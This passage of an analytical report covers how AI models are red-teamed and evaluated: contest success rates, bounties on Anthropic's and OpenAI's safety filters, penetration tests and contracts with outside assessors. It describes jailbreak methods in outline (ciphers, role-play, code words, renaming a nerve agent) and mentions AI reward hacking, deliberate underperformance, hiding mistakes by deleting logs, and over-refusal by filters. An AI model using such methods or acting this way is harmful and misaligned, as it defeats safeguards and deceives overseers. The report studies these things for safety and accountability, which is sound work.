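A success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In the concealment contest, people could try an attack several times before submitting it to the judges. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The earlier contest has a similar gap. Its 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts are about 3.4%, but the paper gives an average of 12.7%, probably because it counts by user session and a session can contain several attempts.

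Even a low rate per attempt can give a determined attacker a good chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is:

$$P(\text{at least one break}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
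|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 139 attempts, which software can make in minutes. If the rate were a tenth of that, the attacker would need about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. That helps only if attempts are expensive or the developer notices them and blocks the account.

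Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts on Tern, the hypothetical assistant, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were *p*, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Statisticians usually rule out only values of *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. For *n* failed attempts, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 attempts, the limit is about 1%. If Tern's true rate were 1%, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 300 attempts. Testers would need about 6,000 attempts with no successes to lower the limit to 0.05%.

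Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. The results for Opus 4.5 don't fit that assumption. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on it across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario if they spread them evenly. At a 0.5% chance per attempt, they should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Some scenarios were probably much easier to break than others, and contestants may have returned to the ones where they had found a weakness. The average rate would then understate the chance of success in the easier scenarios and overstate it in the others.

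Adaptive attackers cause a more serious problem because they learn from failure. Suppose the 300 attempts on Tern were all rewordings of one trick, a fake message from the system's administrator. They would be closer to one independent attempt than to 300, so the 1% limit would be meaningless. An attacker who noticed that Tern's filter ignores comments in a document could succeed on attempt 301 and nearly every attempt after.

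Automated attack tools also repeat the same tricks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden tested two such tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained copies of the model on each collection, then attacked the copies in new ways. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed 19 of 40 tasks, while the other failed 11. The researchers attribute this to the larger collection containing many versions of the same few tricks. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 40 tasks, all chosen because they were known weak spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

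Contest data give some support to the simple formula. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against most models grew roughly in proportion to attempts. For several models, however, successes came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants had found a strong attack and were reusing it. A few skilled people also produced a large share of the successes, so the results might have differed with other contestants. The paper's narrow margin of error for attacks on tool-using agents, 4.68% to 4.96%, doesn't measure that difference.

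### What reaches the public

Forbes counted 11 system cards that mention Gray Swan, including those for GPT-5 and Claude Mythos. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises findings that developers can cite in system cards and submissions to regulators. Any rate in such a card depends on the unit counted. The contest results for Opus 4.5 could correctly be reported as 0.5% of attempts or 35% of scenarios.

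OpenAI's figures from July 2026 show the same difficulty. The company tested GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained in-house, on a copy of Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human red teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, though this figure partly reflects that training. The Decoder gives a rate of about 3.8% for a set of "stronger" prompt injections. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 18 independent attempts.

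If these results hold up, OpenAI may have less need for Gray Swan's human attackers to produce large numbers of attacks. They could still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries, and OpenAI used their contest to benchmark its own tool.

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 tests, 12 of them developed with the chip company NVIDIA. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of completing its task. Five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control over the findings, contrasting them with its private work for AI developers. Clients therefore probably have some say over what the public learns from the private tests.

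### Scale AI's fixed set of prompts

Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers, offers an alternative to contests. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, written in November 2026, Scale staff members Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli describe 1,849 human-written prompts that ask for help with computer attacks. The prompts cover eight kinds of attack and 20 ways of persuading a model to cooperate. In September, Scale sent them to six models, and a language model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to use.

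The worst model, whose weights anyone can download, gave harmful answers to 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed model did so for fewer than 16%, and the best two for fewer than 1% (at most 18 prompts).

All six models faced the same prompts, so their scores are easier to compare than contest results, where attackers choose how much effort to spend on each target. But Scale's test ends after one reply, while an attacker in the Arena can keep trying after a refusal or press for details after a vague answer. A rate below 1% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would resist a persistent attacker. A developer could also train its next model on similar prompts and improve its score without making the model much safer.

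Scale's scoring rules are more useful than a count of refusals, because defenders often need the same tools as attackers. Graders rate the request before they see the answer, then judge how much work the user would still have to do to cause harm. A working vulnerability scanner counts as a moderate failure if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim. The rules also penalise a model for refusing legitimate requests.

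Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and governments, and the article advertises the service. The results may be accurate, but Scale benefits if readers conclude that models differ greatly and that measuring the differences takes expert graders.

### Kolter's two roles

Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. He chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which had four members in late 2025 and can stop the release of a model it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI was already a Gray Swan customer when he joined the board in 2024.

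If the committee uses Gray Swan's tests to decide on a release, its chair, Kolter, would be assessing his own company's work. He also has an interest in OpenAI remaining a customer. OpenAI's competitors have reason to worry too, because Gray Swan learns about weaknesses in their unreleased models while one of its founders oversees safety at OpenAI. No public evidence shows that Kolter's position has influenced a test, a contract or a release.

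The arrangement has some safeguards. OpenAI disclosed his role at Gray Swan when it announced his appointment. He does not sit on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company, though Fortune reports that he can attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. His expertise is also a reason to have him on the committee. Few people know as much about breaking AI models, and many of them work for AI companies or their suppliers.

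Disclosure does not stop Kolter from taking part in decisions that affect his company. When Paul Christiano joined the board, the OpenAI Foundation published a commitment that he would recuse himself from certain matters because of his work as a senior technical adviser. The foundation does not appear to have published a similar commitment for Kolter, though a private one may exist. Gray Swan says it has published a conflict-of-interest policy for its public tests, but its announcement does not give the terms.

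FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, limits its financial dependence on for-profit AI developers by capping income from them at 10% of its annual revenue, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. Gray Swan could not adopt that rule without giving up most of its business. It would be easier for OpenAI to state publicly whether Kolter steps aside when his committee considers Gray Swan's results, and to have a tester with no ties to him repeat any result that could determine whether a model is released.

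## Penetration tests and bug bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI

Gray Swan's contestants attack a model's behaviour, but a thief who wanted the model itself or its users' conversations would attack the developer's computers. AI companies guard against this as banks and airlines do, with penetration tests and bug bounties. Penetration testers are paid for their time, whether or not they find anything. In a bug bounty, the company pays outsiders only for flaws it accepts. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer bounties for jailbreaks too.

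### How a penetration test runs

Suppose Tern's developer hires a firm to test the system that stores Tern's weights. The two sides first agree on the scope, which covers the accounts, servers and applications the testers may attack and the access they start with. Testers who start with no access show how far an outsider could get, while those given an ordinary employee's laptop and password show what a careless or bribed employee could expose.

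The rules of engagement, which come next, set the dates, forbid certain methods (such as knocking a service offline), specify how to handle any customer data the testers find, and list someone to phone if something breaks. The developer also signs an authorisation, because the same acts would be crimes without permission.

The testers then map the systems, look for weaknesses, and exploit them to prove that they are real. A single weakness rarely gives access to the weights. A tester might trick an engineer into revealing a password, find a cloud key in that engineer's files, and use the key to access the stored weights. In the final report, the testers rate the severity of each finding, give the steps to reproduce it, and suggest a fix. After the developer's engineers make the fixes, the testers repeat their attacks, since a hasty fix may block only the exact steps in the report.

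A good report also lists what the testers attacked without success, so the developer learns from failed attacks too. But the findings apply only to the systems in scope, as they stood during the test. Many companies therefore add a longer exercise, which security professionals call red teaming. Only a few managers know about it, so it also tests whether the security staff notice the intruders.

### What a security certificate establishes

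SOC 2 is a report, not a certificate, in which an accounting firm compares a company's security controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, it also samples records from a period of months to check whether staff followed them. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor certifies that the company identifies its risks, assigns each one an owner, and keeps its controls under review.

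Either document gives Tern's customers some reason to believe that the developer closes departing staff's accounts and records who opens sensitive files, but neither measures how hard it would be for a skilled attacker to steal the weights. The developer chooses what the audit covers, so the certificate might apply to the product that customers use but not to the computers that train new models. Neither standard covers the model's safeguards or how a developer's AI agents behave inside its network, which METR and Redwood reviewed at OpenAI in 2026.

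OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's risk management principles as "aligned with" ISO 27001. A company can declare alignment without the outside audit that certification requires.

### What the companies disclose

OpenAI names some of the outside firms that test its security. According to the same report, the security company SpecterOps simulates realistic attacks across OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production environments, partly to improve how well OpenAI detects intruders. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reports that OpenAI has since brought in another firm, Cathedral Systems, to test its AI infrastructure alongside its own researchers. In a project called Defense Factory, OpenAI's engineers use the company's models to find vulnerabilities and test repairs. OpenAI had earlier asked a quarter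 of its developers to set aside time to find and fix weaknesses.

Anthropic appears to have said less about attacks on its own network. Its published accounts of red teaming mostly cover its models and their safeguards. Neither company seems to have described the size, methods or results of any internal team that tries to break into its own systems.

Companies rarely publish penetration-test reports, because attackers could use them to break in until every flaw is fixed. Large customers can often read a summary under a confidentiality agreement. The public knows that SpecterOps tested OpenAI's systems by attacking them, but not what it gained access to, how soon anyone noticed, or what OpenAI fixed.

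### Anthropic's bounties on its classifiers

Anthropic has published far more about attacks on its constitutional classifiers, the filters that Haize Labs helped to test. On 8 August 2024, it announced the first bounty for such attacks. At the time, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Such a technique is especially dangerous because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner would need help with most of them.

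*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports the results. Three of its authors worked for Haize Labs. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and about 183 actively participated. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a description of the defences. An answer passed if it earned at least half the marks of a typical answer from a helpful-only model. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

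The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about the hours people had worked.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical for a product. The most successful participants tended to exploit weaknesses in the grading rather than defeat the filter. Some reworded a question about a toxin until it looked almost harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points for their length. One report seemed to have succeeded completely, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer.

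In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The four shared $55,000. Their methods included ciphers, role-play, and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water".

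A later bounty in 2025 offered up to $25,000 for breaking updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic changed in response to further attacks. Some attackers had scattered a forbidden question through computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had told the model to answer in riddles or code words, which seemed harmless when a filter checked only the answer. Anthropic's new "exchange classifier" checks the answer together with the question. Later versions use a first filter that needs little compute to select conversations for closer checking.

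| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal jailbreaks found by the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

A high-risk break gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The production version refused only 0.05% of real traffic and needs about one-fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing power.

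There is only weak evidence that it is harder to break than the two-stage version. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 high-risk breaks on average. If breaks occur independently, testers would see one or none about half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would see one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payment structure partway through the series.

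Disguising a request can make the model's answers worse, which limits some jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### The terms in 2026

OpenAI's biology bounties have followed a similar course. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to break ChatGPT Agent's safeguards. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent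 and doubled the top reward. Fewer questions and more money should attract more effort, but OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people took part or whether anyone won.

OpenAI's security bounty covers conventional software flaws. OpenAI paid for 409 of them between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average in November.

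| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | OpenAI, security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns the top reward | A new universal jailbreak | A universal jailbreak | An exceptional critical flaw |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Independent researchers |

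Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives participants free access to a copy of the company's most advanced public model with the current filters. In return, they may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit and decides at its sole discretion what counts as substantial harmful information.

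OpenAI opened a third programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, in March 2026. It pays for attacks that hijack an AI agent, but generally not for jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) says that a hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify. This makes reports easier to check but excludes attacks that would still be useful to a criminal. An attack that worked one time in ten would hijack about 100 agents if its instructions were hidden in a web page that 1,000 agents read.

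Anthropic added a HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks after the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted three days after the model's release because Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It suspended access for everyone, then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

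Anthropic and its partners then drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily they could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the software flaw Log4Shell in 2021 would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A bounty that used such a scale could pay more for jailbreaks that do more harm, though Anthropic's announcement of the hacking programme lists no rewards.

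### How payment shapes the search

Excluding the surveys, Anthropic's first classifier bounty paid about $92,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work. That is around $20 an hour, or $12 to $28 across the plausible range of hours. Professional penetration testers usually charge several times as much. A bounty at this rate will mostly attract enthusiasts and people who want the experience, and only some of them will be experts in biology or in attacking filters.

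Participants also have little reason to do more than the payment requires. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were paid once they got answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and might have found more powerful attacks with a stronger incentive. A prize for the first success, like OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, gives people a reason to give up if they think someone else is ahead.

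OpenAI's safety programme pays only for problems with clear steps to fix them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. This suits engineers who need problems they can fix, but it gives researchers no financial reason to spend weeks documenting a fundamental weakness that nobody knows how to fix, such as an agent's tendency to trust text written by strangers.

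An unclaimed prize is weak evidence of safety. Skilled people may not have applied, or may have thought the reward too small. Someone may have found a jailbreak but kept it, sold it, or failed to meet a technical condition of the prize. The bounty for Anthropic's two-stage classifier, for example, produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but expert red teamers outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

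Anthropic at least publishes the number of attempts and estimates of the hours spent. OpenAI gives no such figures for its biology bounty, so outsiders can't calculate even a limit on the true success rate, as they could with data like Gray Swan's. A penetration tester's client, by contrast, would have a list of what the tester tried.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning research that aims to fix flaws and avoids harm. But the policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

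Companies therefore often add a "safe harbour" to their disclosure rules, promising not to take legal action against researchers who follow them. The promise binds only the company that makes it. If a researcher tests Tern by planting instructions on someone else's website, Tern's developer cannot give permission for the website's owner. So OpenAI's safety programme requires researchers to use their own test accounts as victims and to follow other companies' terms when they test connections to outside tools.

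People who look for jailbreaks usually type text into a product they already have permission to use, so they are more likely to lose their accounts than to be prosecuted. An invitation to a bounty removes most of that risk, but only within the programme's rules. Researchers who aren't invited have to rely on the company's general terms. Their tools may also reject their requests, since Fable 5's filters are meant to block requests about penetration testing and bug bounties until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users.

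Some material, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to possess for any reason. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only one, which was not run by an AI developer, gave guidance on such images. Only three of the 12, including Anthropic's but not OpenAI's, accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about Anthropic's and OpenAI's reporting channels.

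A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and whoever finds it usually has to report it to each company separately. Confidentiality agreements make this harder. Under Anthropic's terms, a participant who found that a jailbreak from the bounty also worked on ChatGPT would need Anthropic's permission to tell OpenAI.

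## OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors

OpenAI's outside assessors accept restrictions much like those on Anthropic's bounty participants, but OpenAI has published some of the wording. Its November 2025 account of outside testing ends with contract excerpts that OpenAI calls "illustrative". The excerpts seem to come from more than one agreement, because the outsider is "Supplier" in one and "Researcher" and "Receiving Party" in another. Some assessors may have signed only some of these clauses, and the public can't tell who signed which.

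### The clauses

The confidentiality clause covers nearly everything an assessor learns about OpenAI's business, products and research. It also covers whatever the assessor produces ("the Supplier Work Product") and the terms of the agreement. An assessor may use this information only to do the job. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the assessor already had, or that it properly received from someone else.

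Ownership of the work varies: the assessor either "retains" the right to use its results for research and teaching, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. OpenAI presumably owns the results in the second case, since a company can only license what it controls. The right excludes commercial use in both cases, so a vendor that wrote new test questions for OpenAI might need permission to sell the same test to Google.

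Before publishing, the assessor must submit its text to OpenAI and wait for written approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit it to those grounds or set a deadline for a response. This wording gives the assessor little basis to object if OpenAI holds back an accurate report that reveals nothing confidential. OpenAI has approved several reports, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. There is no public list of reports that it rejected or removed material from.

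The strictest terms cover "Non-Public Models", meaning any models, "including versions and snapshots", that aren't publicly available on the date the assessor wants to publish. The outputs of these models and anything the assessor discovered by using them are confidential. Findings can stay confidential even after a model launches, because assessors often test checkpoints (versions saved during training) and OpenAI may release a later one. The same applies to findings from helpful-only versions, which normally never become public.

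### What an assessor can publish without consent

One excerpt contains an exception that allows an assessor to include results in a non-commercial research publication without approval if they come from the version that OpenAI has made generally available. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI similarly said that evaluators who test the deployed model independently can publish freely, but that results from the pre-release period need approval.

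Suppose an assessor tests Tern, the hypothetical assistant, on these terms. Two weeks before launch, a checkpoint deletes log files to hide its mistakes in 80 of 1,000 runs. After launch, the assessor repeats the test on the public version and finds 30 such runs. It can publish the 3% rate, but it needs consent to publish the 8% rate or to say that the rate fell. Readers would learn how the product behaves, but not which test results the developer had when it decided to launch.

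| What the assessor has | Can it publish without consent? |
|---|---|
| Results of new tests on the released model | Yes, in non-commercial research |
| Results from a checkpoint that never became public | No |
| Results from a helpful-only model | No |
| The developer's unpublished test results or training details | No |
| The terms of the contract | No |

Under the same excerpt, most information stops being confidential two years after it is disclosed, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model. Trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they are secret. Assessors may disclose what a law or court order requires, if they try to limit the disclosure. The excerpts contain no exception for an assessor who finds an urgent danger and wants to warn a government voluntarily, though the full contracts might.

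An assessor bound only by the "Supplier" wording would be more restricted, because that excerpt requires approval for every publication of the assessor's work, with no exception for released models. Anyone with an ordinary account could run the same tests on the public model and publish the results without this approval.

Assessors' findings can also reach the public through the system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows evaluators any summary of their work before release, but has the final say over the card's contents.

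### Three forms of assessment

OpenAI divides its work with outside assessors into three forms. One is independent evaluation, in which outsiders use their own methods to reach their own conclusion about a capability. For GPT-5, these evaluations included tests of hacking, planning laboratory work, deception, and working for long periods without help. OpenAI gave the evaluators early checkpoints and some of its own results. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, which can reveal that a model failed a task on purpose.

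In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In expert probing, specialists try out the model and OpenAI collects their judgements in a survey. Biologists did this for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Experts can recognise a subtle error that an automated grader would miss, but they have to guess what a novice could do with the answers.

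The forms of assessment roughly match the purposes the Frontier Model Forum gives for outside assessment: an independent method, confirmation of the developer's claims, and additional expertise. The forms also provide different kinds of evidence. An independent evaluator can produce a result that contradicts the developer's, whereas a reviewer can usually only show that the developer's result is unreliable.

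### Why outsiders reviewed the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, the downloadable model it released in August 2025. Once the weights were public, OpenAI could not recall them or filter their use, so it had to estimate correctly beforehand what a malicious user could achieve.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made the estimate. OpenAI first retrained a copy of the model, rewarding it for answering harmful requests, until it almost never refused. For biology, OpenAI trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The retrained copies generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous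 capability.

The imagined attacker had strong technical skills and could spend millions of dollars on computing. OpenAI also used its internal training software, which outsiders don't have. It therefore asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to check the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and methods, and had an hour to question the authors.

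The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. It added training data on fixing laboratory protocols, replaced an outdated virology test, tried giving the model better tools, and wrote a new test with questions that could not have leaked into the training data. Several of these changes could have produced a more alarming result, so the review made it harder for OpenAI to reach its reassuring conclusion.

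METR (2025) reports that OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope for the review, and that a confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, which is dated 23 October, 11 weeks after the release.

Outsiders also tested the retrained model, though they hadn't retrained it themselves. SecureBio found that it generally performed better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, the strongest open model then available, but less reliably than o3. The comparison with R1-0528 mattered because OpenAI justified the release partly by arguing that gpt-oss added little to the biological abilities of existing open models. Two stronger open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished, so for those models OpenAI's argument depended on its own test, from which it concluded that they were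 competitive with gpt-oss.

The review was a reasonable choice because repeating the work would have been costly, but outsiders also lacked permission to repeat it. OpenAI could have lent an outside team its computers and training software under supervision. Reviewers can spot an outdated test from a description, but they can't show what a different training approach would have achieved. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that further training on the material OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more dangerous. A second team might have tried more data, better tools or that further training.

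### Does unconditional payment make assessors independent?

OpenAI doesn't name the assessors who decline its offer of payment, so a reader of a system card may not know whether the assessor behind a reassuring paragraph was paid.

Because the fee doesn't depend on the results, the main financial pressure on a paid assessor is the hope of future contracts, which together can be worth several times the fee. Suppose an assessor earns $200,000 per model and has a 90% chance of being rehired after each job. It can expect nine more jobs on average. If a harsh report reduced its chance of getting the next job to 60%, with the usual 90% after that, it could expect only six. The report would therefore cost the assessor about $600,000 in expected future income.

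These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that OpenAI drops critical assessors. There are also pressures against leniency. An assessor that missed a danger could lose its reputation and its other clients, and a developer that dismissed a respected critic might attract bad publicity. But there would be bad publicity only if people found out, and under terms like OpenAI's, a dismissed assessor might be unable to explain what it had found.

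An assessor that declines payment still needs the developer to give it access to the next model. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic connected with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations claim to be independent of AI companies but are not, and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from the companies. The first objection is hard to dismiss while the developer can end the relationship without giving a reason. The second depends on what the public would have without these evaluators. If the only alternative were the companies' own tests, losing the evaluators would reduce the companies' burden of proof even further.

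The Frontier Model Forum's founding members would provide the first money for the common fund that Tech Policy Press proposes. The forum represents the developers, so someone else would need to choose the assessors. The fund also would not get those assessors access unless developers agreed to accept them.

A longer contract would also help. If OpenAI had to give an assessor access to its next four models whatever the first report concluded, the assessor would risk much less by writing a harsh report. The published excerpts don't commit OpenAI to this.

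### Levels of access and what they can miss

An honest assessor can still miss a danger (a false negative) if it can't examine the model closely enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies outside tests by how deeply testers can examine the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. It combines these factors into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

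| Level | What testers can do | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| No access before release | Use the public product after launch | Abilities hidden by safeguards, and any danger before launch |
| AL1 ("black box") | Send prompts with filters off, use helpful-only versions, read the chain of thought | Rare behaviour, hidden triggers, abilities that prompting doesn't bring out |
| AL2 ("grey box") | Also retrain the model on their own data and see the probability of each output token | Problems that show only in the model's internal activity |
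| AL3 ("white box") | Also inspect and alter internal activity, and change how retraining works | Whatever current methods can't find or interpret |

The main weakness of AL1 is that testers see only the answers they happen to draw. If Tern picks a harmful option in a multiple-choice test once in 10,000 tries, a tester who runs the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. At AL2, the tester could read the probability of each option from a single run. When a model does badly on a hacking test, briefly retraining it on similar tasks can help testers tell whether it lacks the skill or only needs a little practice to show it.

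AL3 access could help testers detect a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. They could look for signs of that recognition in the model's internal activity, or alter the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried this level of access on a closed model. The evidence for its benefits comes from open models. AL3 also carries the greatest risk of leaks, though even the token probabilities available at AL2 can reveal details of a model's design. Testers could reduce this risk by working through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises.

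The quality of an assessment also depends on how much information and time the evaluator has. An evaluator that doesn't know what was in the training data may mistake a memorised answer for skill. For GPT-5, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own, which is less useful than seeing OpenAI's results. Testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

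Every level in the taxonomy includes at least 20 business days (four weeks) of access, which the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI's survey answers suggest that it gave outside testers of o3 less time. For the longest continuous access, OpenAI chose "more than two weeks", although "more than three weeks" was an option. The testers could use helpful-only models and switch off the filters, as AL1 requires, but OpenAI capped how many queries they could send, which makes rare behaviour harder to find.

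Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 feasible for the companies and suggest it for models much more capable than their predecessors. They based the levels on public information, so some evaluators may have had deeper access than they recorded.

### OpenAI's playbook and the evaluators' minimum conditions

Even assessors with good access can get a misleading score if the test is badly set up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) focuses on this problem. Much of it concerns the harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. A model may finish a long task in one harness and fail it in another.

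OpenAI argues that the right harness depends on the claim being tested. Someone measuring what Tern can do should use the strongest realistic setup. To compare Tern with a competitor, a tester should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and run both models in the same harness or harnesses. Anyone testing safeguards should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent would have the resources to carry out. Confusing these aims causes errors. For example, a basic harness might compare two models fairly but make both look less dangerous than they are.

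The playbook also asks evaluators to check for refusals, faulty questions, leaked answers, deliberate underperformance and reward hacking. These can greatly change a result. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task it can complete measured by how long a person would take, at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours when METR excluded successes that came from reward hacking.

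OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least one baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent. Both should reduce false negatives, since OpenAI knows its models well. But evaluators who rely on the developer's tools and advice are more likely to share its blind spots. They can still add their own harnesses if they have time.

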